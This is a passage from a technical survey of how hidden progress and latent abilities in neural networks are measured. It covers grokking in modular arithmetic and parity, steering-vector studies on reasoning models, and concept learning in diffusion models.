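|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both frequencies give 2 the top score but have different runners-up, so adding their scores widens the lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters more with 113 candidates, because at any single frequency the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The network studied most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies.

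They checked this account by editing the trained network. When they deleted everything from its output scores except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the deleted parts had been slightly harmful. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines of those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. Few networks have had their workings checked this closely, though the check covers one small network on one task.

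### Restricted and excluded loss

A progress measure is a quantity that changes gradually during training while task accuracy still looks flat. Nanda and colleagues built two by taking the key frequencies from the finished network and looking for them at earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they used a Fourier transform to rewrite the network's output scores as a sum of waves in the inputs $a$ and $b$.

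- Restricted loss: keep only the constant term and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, delete the rest, and compute the loss. A low value means that the general algorithm works on its own.
- Excluded loss: delete only the key frequencies, keep the rest, and compute the loss on the training examples. A high value means that the network now relies on the general algorithm even for examples it had memorized.

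Excluded loss works because memorized answers follow no regular pattern in $a$ and $b$. Their contribution should spread thinly over all the frequencies, so deleting five frequencies does little damage to them. Both measures are causal interventions on the output. Restricted loss is also in the same units as test loss, which avoids the mismatch between probe scores and task scores described in the previous section.

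The two measures divide the main training run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network memorizes the training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, it relies increasingly on the general algorithm to answer the training pairs. This change is not visible in the training or test loss, because the training answers were already right and the test answers are still wrong. The internal change therefore starts about 8,000 steps before the test loss drops, a period that makes up 85% of the training up to that point.

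Test accuracy doesn't rise until cleanup because the network's output is the sum of the two solutions. On a training pair, both raise the score of the right answer. On a new pair, the general algorithm still does, but the memorized solution adds large, unrelated scores, so the right answer gets the highest score only once the general algorithm outweighs the memorized solution. This happens through weight decay. Once the general algorithm handles the training pairs, the weights that store memorized answers no longer reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty on them, so they shrink.

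However, the general algorithm was not quite finished when test accuracy rose. Restricted loss kept falling through cleanup, while the embedding became sharply more concentrated on a few frequencies. The first internal change came 8,000 steps before the first visible one, but the completed representation had a much shorter lead, if any.

The long delay also depends on scarce data. The networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of all pairs. With 60% or more they generalized straight away, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 steps. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or another way of limiting the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, produced grokking in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. In the plotted run without any such limit, excluded loss did not rise, which is a useful check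 on it as a sign of coming generalization.

### Hidden progress in learning parity

Researchers found the gradual change in modular addition by reverse-engineering a trained network. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by analyzing the mathematics of training. In their task, sparse parity, the input is a string of $n$ random signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the signs at $k$ fixed positions, which the network must discover. With 50 signs and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible triples.

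The task is hard because a partly correct guess does no better than a random one. Someone who guesses a triple with two of the three positions right will still predict the label correctly exactly half the time. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how close a learner is to the right triple, and one might expect a network to find it only by chance.

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen configurations of small networks on strings of 10 to 30 signs with two to four relevant positions. Nearly all of them showed a long plateau followed by a rapid fall in error, and several observations counted against luck:

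- A random search is more likely to succeed on its first guess than on any later one, but in a million runs none finished near the start.
- Runs that began from the same random weights finished at similar times even when they saw different data.
- Making the network wider, which would speed up a random search in proportion, stopped helping beyond a certain size.

Barak and colleagues' explanation is that the first update to the weights already contains a weak signal about which positions are relevant. For example, a neuron whose weights all start at 1 is active when most of the signs are positive. The average update to its weight at position $i$ depends on how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with the label multiplied by the sign at $i$. If $i$ is relevant, its sign appears twice in that product and cancels, leaving $k-1$ signs. Otherwise, the product has $k+1$ signs. The neuron's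 activity correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so the relevant weights get a slightly different push from the others. This difference, which the researchers call a Fourier gap, shrinks with the length of the string, roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Noise would hide it in a single small batch, but training repeats the push at every step.

This suggested a progress measure, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training:

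$$\rho(w_{0:t}) = \lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_\infty$$

In the plots, this quantity climbs steadily while loss and accuracy stay flat. It also distinguishes a network that is gradually amplifying the right positions from one that is training on noise.

They also proved that a plateau occurs in a simplified network that splits the input into $k$ equal blocks, each with one relevant position, and multiplies the blocks' weighted sums. When all the weights start at 1 and training follows the average gradient, the irrelevant weights don't change and each relevant weight $w$ grows according to $dw/dt = w^{k-1}$. For $k = 3$ the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$, with time scaled so that the weight becomes infinite at $t = 1$. With blocks of 1,000 positions, the accuracy at each point is as follows.

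| Training time $t$ | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50.8% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.8% |

Halfway through, the relevant weight has doubled, but it is still much smaller than the combined random contribution of the other 999 weights in its block, which is about 32. Accuracy rises only when the two are comparable. Barak and colleagues prove more generally that, for three or more relevant positions, the share of training time the network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 1 as the blocks grow.

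In two configurations that used a polynomial in place of the usual activation function, the error appeared to fall in a straight line from the start, with no plateau. Whether progress on the same learning problem is hidden can therefore depend on the network.

### Why the general solution wins late

Barak and colleagues mostly gave their networks fresh examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorize. When they trained on a small fixed set with weight decay, the networks first memorized it and then grokked. This leaves open why a network that already gets every training example right would replace its solution.

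Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer in terms of cost. A circuit, in their usage, is an internal mechanism that maps inputs to output scores. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Even at 100% training accuracy, the network can lower the prediction loss by making its scores larger and hence more confident, but larger scores need larger weights, and those raise the second term. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores from smaller weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

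Grokking then needs a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that both fit the training data, with the generalizing circuit being more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues used a toy model made of two fixed lookup tables to show that these conditions are sufficient. One table gives the right answer on every example, while the other is right on the training examples and confidently wrong on the test examples. The model learns only a weight for each table, $w_G$ for the general one and $w_M$ for the memorizing one.

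In this toy model, a small shift in weight from the memorizing table to the general one takes test accuracy from 0% to 100% without changing the training results. If $w_G = 5$ and $w_M = 6$, every training answer gets a score of 11 and every test answer is wrong. If $w_G = 6$ and $w_M = 5$, the training score is still 11 and every test answer is right. In the simulation, the general table gained appreciable weight only by step 2,500 and then displaced the memorizing one. With a less efficient general table, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the test loss fell at once and there was no grokking, so a long lead requires the general solution to be slower to learn as well as more efficient.

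The account also made untested predictions. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below some critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on modular addition until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of the data. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also expected that near this size the memorizing and generalizing circuits might end up with similar strength, and at least six of 200 runs ended with a late rise to middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%.

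Predictions made in advance and then confirmed are better evidence than an explanation fitted to known curves. But the account is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent has a built-in tendency with a similar effect. They also do not explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. For parity, the growth equation above explains this, because each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the others and all of them start small. Nobody has shown that the same explanation holds for modular addition.

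### Separating the representation from the readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides the network into two parts, whereas the accounts so far treat memorizing and generalizing as two solutions side by side. The output is $f(x) = W\phi_\theta(x)$, where the encoder $\phi_\theta$ is everything up to the last layer and the readout $W$ is the last layer. The paper tracks each part separately on modular addition, on composing permutations of five objects, and on sparse parity, using both a transformer and a simpler feed-forward network for each task.

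One measure of the representation is its critical dimension. The internal activity for all the inputs that share an answer forms a cloud of points, with one cloud for each answer. These clouds are projected onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can still separate the clouds at least half the time. A low value means the answers are well separated when viewed from most directions, so even a crude readout could tell them apart.

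Chou and colleagues describe a rival view, proposed by Kumar and colleagues in 2023, that grokking is a switch from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy stage, the network's features barely change from their random starting point and the readout does nearly all the fitting. The features reorganize only later. On a strict reading of this view, the critical dimension should stay flat during the plateau and drop when test accuracy rises, so there would be no internal progress to detect during most of the delay.

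Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension fell throughout training in all six combinations of task and network. About 20% to 80% of the total fall on training inputs, and 5% to 50% on test inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. The representation therefore changed during the plateau, at least in these settings. Kumar and colleagues' theory may still hold for the setting in which they developed it, a two-layer network on a regression problem. The figures for test inputs also give the rival view some support. At the low end, 95% of the fall came after test accuracy had started to rise, so tracking the critical dimension on those inputs would have given very little advance evidence of the rise.

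They conclude that the readout adapts to the training examples before the representation is good enough to generalize. Their evidence is a score for how well the geometry of the internal activity matches the labels. Under idealized assumptions, this score equals the speed at which a fresh readout would start to learn. Before grokking, the score is much higher on training examples than on test examples. The gap is typically largest after training accuracy reaches 100% and before test accuracy begins to rise, and it closes as grokking completes. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

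That score is less direct than it sounds, because it depends only on the encoder's activity and the labels, not on the readout's weights. It shows that the encoder organizes training inputs better than test inputs, and Chou and colleagues infer from this the direction in which the readout will learn. They separate the encoder from the readout more cleanly when they compare the network's accuracy with that of a new linear probe fitted to the same activity, since the difference between the two comes only from the readout.

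They applied that comparison to a supposed case of grokking in handwritten-digit recognition, where an earlier study had scaled up the starting weights and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. During the plateau, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. Final test accuracy was around 80%, although a standard method from before deep learning reaches nearly 98% on the task. With ordinary starting weights and more data, the delay disappeared. A late rise in test accuracy therefore does not by itself mean that a good representation was forming before the rise.

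### Measures that do not need the finished algorithm

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, notes as a limitation that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted and excluded loss are clear examples. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks on addition modulo 109, and each ended up with a different set of four or five key frequencies. Someone watching one of those runs at step 2,000 could not have computed its restricted loss, because they could not have known which frequencies to keep.

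A researcher who learns only after training what to look for can still establish when a representation first appeared. The main risk is missing an earlier one. If a network began with one set of frequencies and then switched to another, restricted loss would date the representation too late. For early warning, not knowing what to look for until afterwards is a serious problem. Nanda and colleagues also point out that, even with their measures, they had no way to tell in advance how far a curve must move before test accuracy rises.

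Some measures avoid the first problem. The weight-change measure for parity requires only the starting and current weights, and the critical dimension requires only the labels. One measure in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) partly avoids it. This measure is the share of the embedding's Fourier power in its eight strongest frequencies, so a researcher must know that the task is periodic but need not know the network's particular solution. Another measure in the paper compares how similar the network's activity is across unseen inputs with the same answer and across those with different answers.

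The paper also intervened on the representation. It trained some networks with a prior that favored the task's true structure, and others with a shuffled version of that structure or with a control matched only for the size of the weights. With the true structure, activity for unseen inputs began to cluster by answer thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped, and accuracy jumped as the clustering neared completion. Neither control formed the structure during the plateau. Across all 95 runs, no network generalized before its representation measures changed. This is stronger evidence for the order than a single run can give, although it is compatible with even a very short lead.

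Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, went furthest in dispensing with knowledge of the task. Their measure asks whether groups of neurons carry information jointly that no neuron carries alone. For a set $Z$ of $n$ variables, they compute the O-information

$$\Omega_n(Z) = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z \setminus Z_j)\right]$$

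where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and $Z \setminus Z_j$ is the set without its $j$th member. Suppose that three neurons all carry the same random bit. Then $\Omega = 1 + 3(1-1) = 1$, and the positive sign indicates redundancy. Now suppose that two neurons carry independent random bits and a third is on only when they differ. Any two of them determine the third, but no single one reveals anything about another, and $\Omega = 2 + 3(1-2) = -1$. The negative sign indicates synergy.

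Clauw and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten groups by similarity and searched every combination of groups for the most synergistic and the most redundant. With strong weight decay, synergy peaked early in training and then fell as test accuracy improved. All three settings that led to grokking showed this early peak. Networks with far too much weight decay or unsuitable starting weights had synergy that was lower or quickly collapsed, and they never grokked.

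These results show that a signal defined without reference to the algorithm can change before accuracy does, but they only partly answer the objection. The comparison covers seven settings of one tiny network, and Clauw and colleagues call for more models and for statistical tests. With weak weight decay, synergy rose, fell and rose again before the network generalized, so someone who saw only the fall could easily have concluded that the network would not generalize. They also identify some of the training phases partly from the test loss at the time, which reintroduces hindsight.

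Their causal test was inconclusive too. They switched off all but the most synergistic group of neurons and trained that group. With strong weight decay, it generalized in fewer epochs than the full network. But in the networks with a clear synergy peak, the neurons outside the group did not do much worse when trained the same way, so the measure had not isolated the neurons responsible for generalizing. Later sections cover other signals that do not depend on a finished algorithm, including a collapse in the rank of internal activity during modular arithmetic, and attempts to predict grokking from the first part of a run.

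## Abilities present in a network before ordinary prompts bring them out

In modular addition, memorized answers hide the general algorithm until weight decay shrinks them. An ability can also stay hidden because the part of the network that could carry it out never receives the request in a usable form. A hidden capability is an ability that internal edits or unusual inputs can bring out but ordinary prompts cannot yet. Finding one suggests that part of the network could do the task before the network's answers showed it, provided that the edit did not create the ability.

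### An image generator with one combination held out

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied a small diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Each training image was 32 pixels square and showed one circle. The training set had 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and none of small blue circles. Each image came with a short list of numbers giving the circle's color (as amounts of red, green and blue) and its size. These numbers served as the prompt, so the researchers could prompt any checkpoint for a small blue circle.

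Park and colleagues say a model has the capability to alter a concept if, for every class of images it saw in training, it can produce the class that differs only in that concept, for example in color but not size. Their definition doesn't specify how the image is requested, so images produced by editing the model's internal activity also count.

They tracked learning in what they call concept space, a coordinate system with one axis for each property that varies in the data. Here one axis runs from red to blue and the other from large to small. A separate classifier, which had scored 100% on test images from the same source, identified the color and size of the circles that each checkpoint drew. For a given request, the classifier's average outputs give each checkpoint's position in the space, and successive checkpoints trace a path. The path is computed only from finished images, so it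 measures the model's behavior without requiring access to its internal activity.

### Concept signal and the sudden turn

How fast the model learns a property depends on how much that property changes the image. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the process that turns a list of properties $z$ into an image, the concept signal of property $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{G}(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

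The researchers varied the strength of the color signal by changing the contrast between red and blue. In a strong version, red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). In a weak version, red is (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and blue is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). A pixel of the wrong color has a squared error of 1.28 in the strong version and 0.08 in the weak one, so training penalizes the mistake about 16 times as heavily in the strong version. As expected, the model needed fewer steps to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles when the color contrast was higher. It also needed fewer steps when the difference in size was larger.

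The relative strength of the signals also determines what the model draws before it gets the combination right. When size has the stronger signal, a request for a small blue circle at first produces small red ones. When color has the stronger signal, it produces large blue ones. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, because the model draws the training class that shares the property with the stronger signal. In concept space, the model's path first heads toward the corner for that class, then turns sharply toward the correct one. The more unequal the signals, the closer the path gets to the wrong corner and the longer the model takes to produce the correct combination.

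A simple equation reproduces the shape of these paths. It describes a point that moves toward a target, while the target itself slides from the memorized corner $\tilde{z}$ to the correct corner $\hat{z}$:

$$d(t) = \tilde{z} + (\hat{z}-\tilde{z})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-\hat{t})}}$$

The target sits at the memorized corner long before time $\hat{t}$, is halfway to the correct corner at $\hat{t}$, and approaches the correct corner afterwards. Because the time of the shift is an input to the equation, the equation describes the turn but doesn't explain why it happens when it does.

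### Latent intervention and overprompting

Park and colleagues suspected that the model had already learned to combine size and color by the turn, while it was still drawing the wrong circles. They tested this by asking saved checkpoints for small blue circles in two unusual ways.

Overprompting exaggerates the request. Where ordinary blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), they tried five values ranging from that color to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and reported the best accuracy of the five. Latent intervention leaves the request alone and edits $h$, the internal vector that the model computes from it:

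$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}$$

To find $h_{\text{blue}}$, the researchers fed the model an extreme blue, took the direction of the resulting vector, and measured how much of $h$ already pointed that way. They found $h_{\text{large}}$ similarly. The edit strengthens the blue component and weakens the large one, and they tried four values each for the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The results below are from five runs with different random seeds.

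| Method | Starts to work at about | Runs in which it works |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Step 8,000 | Some of the five |
| Overprompting | Step 6,000 | All five |
| Latent intervention | Step 6,000 | All five |

In the runs where the plain prompt succeeded, the unusual methods succeeded about 2,000 steps earlier, a lead equal to a quarter of the training the plain prompt needed. In the other runs, the plain prompt failed to bring out the ability.

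Both methods began to work at about the same step, when the path turned in concept space. Classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making diffusion models follow their prompts more closely, also helped only after the turn.

The model has a small embedding module that converts the request into the vector $h$ and a larger network that draws the image. In a further experiment, the researchers put the embedding module from the final checkpoint into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, the earlier checkpoints could then draw small blue circles on an ordinary request, starting at about the same step as with the other two methods. In those runs, the drawing network could already produce the image before the embedding module could convert the request correctly. This resembles the gap between representation and readout in grokking, except that the part that develops late is at the input end.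 In other runs the swap did not make the ability appear earlier, so this explanation doesn't cover every seed.

Park and colleagues contrast their result with grokking, where internal measures improve gradually. In their model, even the edited checkpoints went from failure to success abruptly, and they suggest that learning a concept is a kind of phase transition. Their evidence that the ability appears before ordinary prompts bring it out is stronger than their evidence that it appears abruptly. For overprompting, they scored color and size jointly, which can exaggerate a jump, as exact-match accuracy can.

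Monitoring this model with overprompting would have given about 2,000 steps' notice before the plain prompt worked, but no advance notice of the turn itself, which is not visible in either the loss or the accuracy curve.

### Evidence beyond colored circles

Incomplete training prompts can also hide an ability. In a variant with circles and triangles, the researchers held out blue triangles and deleted the word "red" from some of the prompts for red triangles. The more prompts they changed, the more slowly the model learned, and the triangles it drew when asked for blue ones shifted to purple and then to red. With half of these prompts changed, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while the plain prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

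They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "female", "smiling" and "with hat". When they held out women with hats, the plain prompt had not produced one by the end of the run at 2 million steps, but latent intervention began to work at around step 500,000. When they held out smiling women, the path turned as it had for the circles, but the model had not fully generalized by the end.

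From these results, Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, and that plain prompts may take arbitrarily long to bring them out. They note that their setup is simple, mostly synthetic, and limited to properties that vary independently. Their evidence from a large model is slight. Overprompting helped Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used image generator, to combine properties, but they tested only the finished model, so the result does not show whether the ability appeared in training before plain prompts could bring it out.

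### Whether an edit reveals an ability or supplies it

An intervention that makes a network succeed might have supplied the skill rather than brought out one the network already had. When Ravulapalli and Chadha steered a language model toward the correct answer, they had to know the answer in advance. This objection applies less to the circle experiments, because the request included "blue" and "small", and overprompting only exaggerates a property that the prompt names.

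The early checkpoints are the most useful control. If an extreme blue by itself made any partly trained generator draw small blue circles, it would have worked at step 3,000 as well. It didn't, so something in the model must have changed by step 6,000.

Choosing the best of several settings favors the unusual methods, since the plain prompt gets only one try. If every setting had a true accuracy of 50% and the researchers scored each on 32 images, the best of five would average about 60% and the best of 16 about 66%. An advantage of this size could shift an onset slightly, but it could not turn near-total failure into near-total success.

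The result could also mean that the model has only half-learned the ability at step 6,000. When the circle is small, the model may respond to color so weakly that it treats ordinary blue as red, and the exaggerated request may make up for this by giving a stronger signal. The embedding swap counts against this interpretation in the runs where it worked, because the request was ordinary and the drawing network was unchanged. In the remaining runs, this interpretation fits the evidence just as well.

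Other interventions need other controls. If researchers add a vector to a network's activity, they should compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same size. If they fit the vector by training, they should also check whether the same procedure produces the skill in a network that is supposed to lack it. The next three studies apply these controls to abilities that appear during fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained language model.

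### Tracking objects before and after fine-tuning

Language models that receive extra training on arithmetic or code often get better at keeping track of objects described in a text, even without training on that task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether the improvement came from a new mechanism. They gave models prompts that listed the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what was in one of the boxes. The objects never move, so the model only has to find the right statement and retrieve the object.

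"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" first located the mechanism for tracking which object is in which box in the base model, Llama-7B. The researchers ran the model on a normal prompt and on a scrambled one with different boxes and objects. Then they copied the activity along one internal connection at a time from the scrambled run into the normal run. They counted a connection as important if copying its activity made the correct object less likely. After pruning, this left a circuit of 72 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

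The circuit's 72 heads were tested by replacing the output of every other head with its average value, which removes any information specific to the prompt. The same 72 heads were tested this way in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Guessing among the seven objects would score 0.14.

| Model | Extra training | Full model | 72-head circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
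| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small add-on weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Keeping 72 randomly chosen heads, the same number as in the circuit, achieves nothing. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads alone account for six or seven of those points. Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic-trained models from scratch and found circuits of 175 heads. These included nearly all of the original heads, and the added heads did the same jobs.

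The mechanism tracks the requested box's position in the list. Some heads detect this position, others carry it to the end of the prompt, and a last group, the value fetchers, retrieves the object at that position. When the researchers replaced the position-carrying heads' activity with activity from a prompt whose answer was elsewhere in the list, the model tended to name the object at that other position.

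They then ran the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and the base model, Llama-7B, and copied the output of selected heads from the first into the second. Copying the value fetchers' output raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. But these heads carry the answer itself, so the copying may have supplied the answer rather than brought out an ability the base model already had. The result for the position-passing heads is more informative. Copying their output also raised accuracy substantially, although the base model still had to find and retrieve the object with its own later heads.

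Fine-tuning evidently reused a mechanism that pretraining had built. But the base model already answered two thirds of the questions correctly, so the ability was visible before fine-tuning improved it. The study compares only finished models, and Prakash and colleagues leave the question of when the circuit improved during fine-tuning to future work.

### A direction in the base model that causes backtracking only after fine-tuning

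Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often abandon one line of reasoning and try another, typically after a word such as "Wait". Base models rarely do this. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning text.

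They used a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a network's activity while it writes. An earlier study, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), had already used such vectors to make distilled models backtrack more or less. To build one, Ward and colleagues took reasoning text from the fine-tuned model and had another language model, GPT-4o, mark where it backtracked. They then averaged the activity shortly before those points and subtracted the average over the text as a whole:

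$$v = \text{mean activity before backtracking} - \text{mean activity overall}$$

The best positions were about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The new step was to also run the same text through the base model and compute a second vector from its activity.

The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as strongly as the reasoning model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated directions in such a large space score close to 0. The base model already had the direction, but neither vector made it backtrack because nothing in it turned the direction into backtracking.

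Several controls support the claim that this direction is special. The backtracking vector had a larger effect than the average activity, random noise, an amplified copy of the activity already present, or vectors taken from sentences that set up a problem or made a deduction. Noise did make the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, however, so some of the behavior is easy to provoke. The base model's vector does not simply make the word "wait" more likely at the output.

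It is unclear what the direction represents in the base model. It is active in many contexts, including ones where no backtracking follows, and does not cleanly predict backtracking when used as a probe. Ward and colleagues suspect that it corresponds to a more abstract concept and is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They studied a single model and describe the result as an existence proof.

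In the circles case, an edit could make the image generator draw the missing combination, so the ability was already there. The base model had only an ingredient of backtracking, since no edit made it backtrack. A researcher with only the base model would also have had trouble finding that ingredient, because the vector came from text that the later model wrote.

### What reasoning training adds

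If base models contain ingredients of this kind, they may already be able to carry out the individual steps of reasoning and only need to learn when to use each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of a base model and the reasoning model trained from it.

They began by sorting the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, according to patterns in its internal activity. For each category, they trained one steering vector for the base model, along with a small network that sets how strongly to apply it. Then both models read along as the hybrid wrote an answer. Where the two agreed on the next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activity determined a category, and the hybrid took the base model's next token after steering it with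 that category's vector. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

They built nine such pairs. In four, the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good attempts of its own. In four others, it had learned by distillation, training to imitate reasoning text from a stronger model. The last pair combined both methods. Some results on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, show the difference (all figures are percentages).

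| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 93.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 45.6 | 44.0 | 94.3 | −3.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 31.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29.1 |

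Across three math tests, recovery averaged about 76% for reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but the four distilled pairs in their results average 8.5%, and the average reaches 11% only if the mixed model is included. The larger reinforcement-trained models did less well on harder problems. The 32B hybrid closed 59.8% of the gap on one test and 49.2% on another.

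In the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement-trained pairs, the researchers removed parts of the hybrid to see which ones mattered. The complete hybrid recovered about 77% of the gap in both pairs.

| Change to the hybrid | Recovery, 1.5B and 32B |
|---|---|
| Random category at each disagreement | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same size | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
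| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

Negative figures mean the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. The vectors therefore have to point in the learned directions, because disturbing the base model at the right moments is not enough.

It is harder to tell how much the reasoning model, which runs alongside throughout, contributes. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied to 5% to 12% of tokens, cannot carry enough information to produce correct answers by themselves, but by a rough count they could. In a 300-token solution with 30 steered tokens, the choice of positions can carry up to about 140 bits and the choice among 15 vectors another 117, while a whole number below 1,000 takes about ten. This is only an upper limit, and vectors trained to induce general behaviors, such as checking a result, are poorly suited to transmitting digits. But a disagreement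 between the two models can coincide with an arithmetic slip, and steering at that point gives the base model information about where it went wrong. The listed controls do not separate this kind of hint from guidance about which type of step to take next.

The contrast between training methods is better evidence. All three 32B reasoning models in the table started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and went through the same procedure. If the procedure could supply reasoning on its own, it should have worked for all of them. On GSM8K, it steered 23.3% of tokens in the distilled pair and 11.5% in the reinforcement-trained pair, but recovered only a third as much of the gap in the distilled pair. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation changes the steps themselves. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge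 that the low recovery for distillation could instead reflect weaknesses in how they trained the vectors. Their categories also lean toward mathematics.

The hybrid recovered essentially nothing on their smallest distilled Llama pair, which is the pair Ward and colleagues studied. This is consistent with Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model contained a direction related to backtracking, but that steering with it produced neither backtracking nor better reasoning. The fact that later training reuses a representation is therefore weaker evidence of an early ability than success under steering.

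### Maps that a model builds from its prompt and fails to use

So far, "earlier" has meant earlier in training. A trained model can also build a representation while it reads a prompt, without any change to its weights. In that case, "earlier" means after fewer tokens, and the order in which representations and abilities appear within a prompt doesn't show the order in which training produced them.

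In *ICLR*, a paper on the in-context learning of representations, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models long sequences of unrelated words. They assigned one word to each location on a hidden grid or similar layout and generated each sequence by a random walk between locations. As the sequence got longer, the models' activity for the words came to mirror the layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can use such a map. It calls a representation inert with respect to a prompt if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response.

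They studied four open models, three sizes of Gemma 3 and OLMo-2-13B, on grids of 16 and 25 locations and lines of the same lengths. One measure of the map compares the distances between neighboring words with the distances between all words. If $h_i$ is the average activity for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbors and 0 otherwise, the measure is

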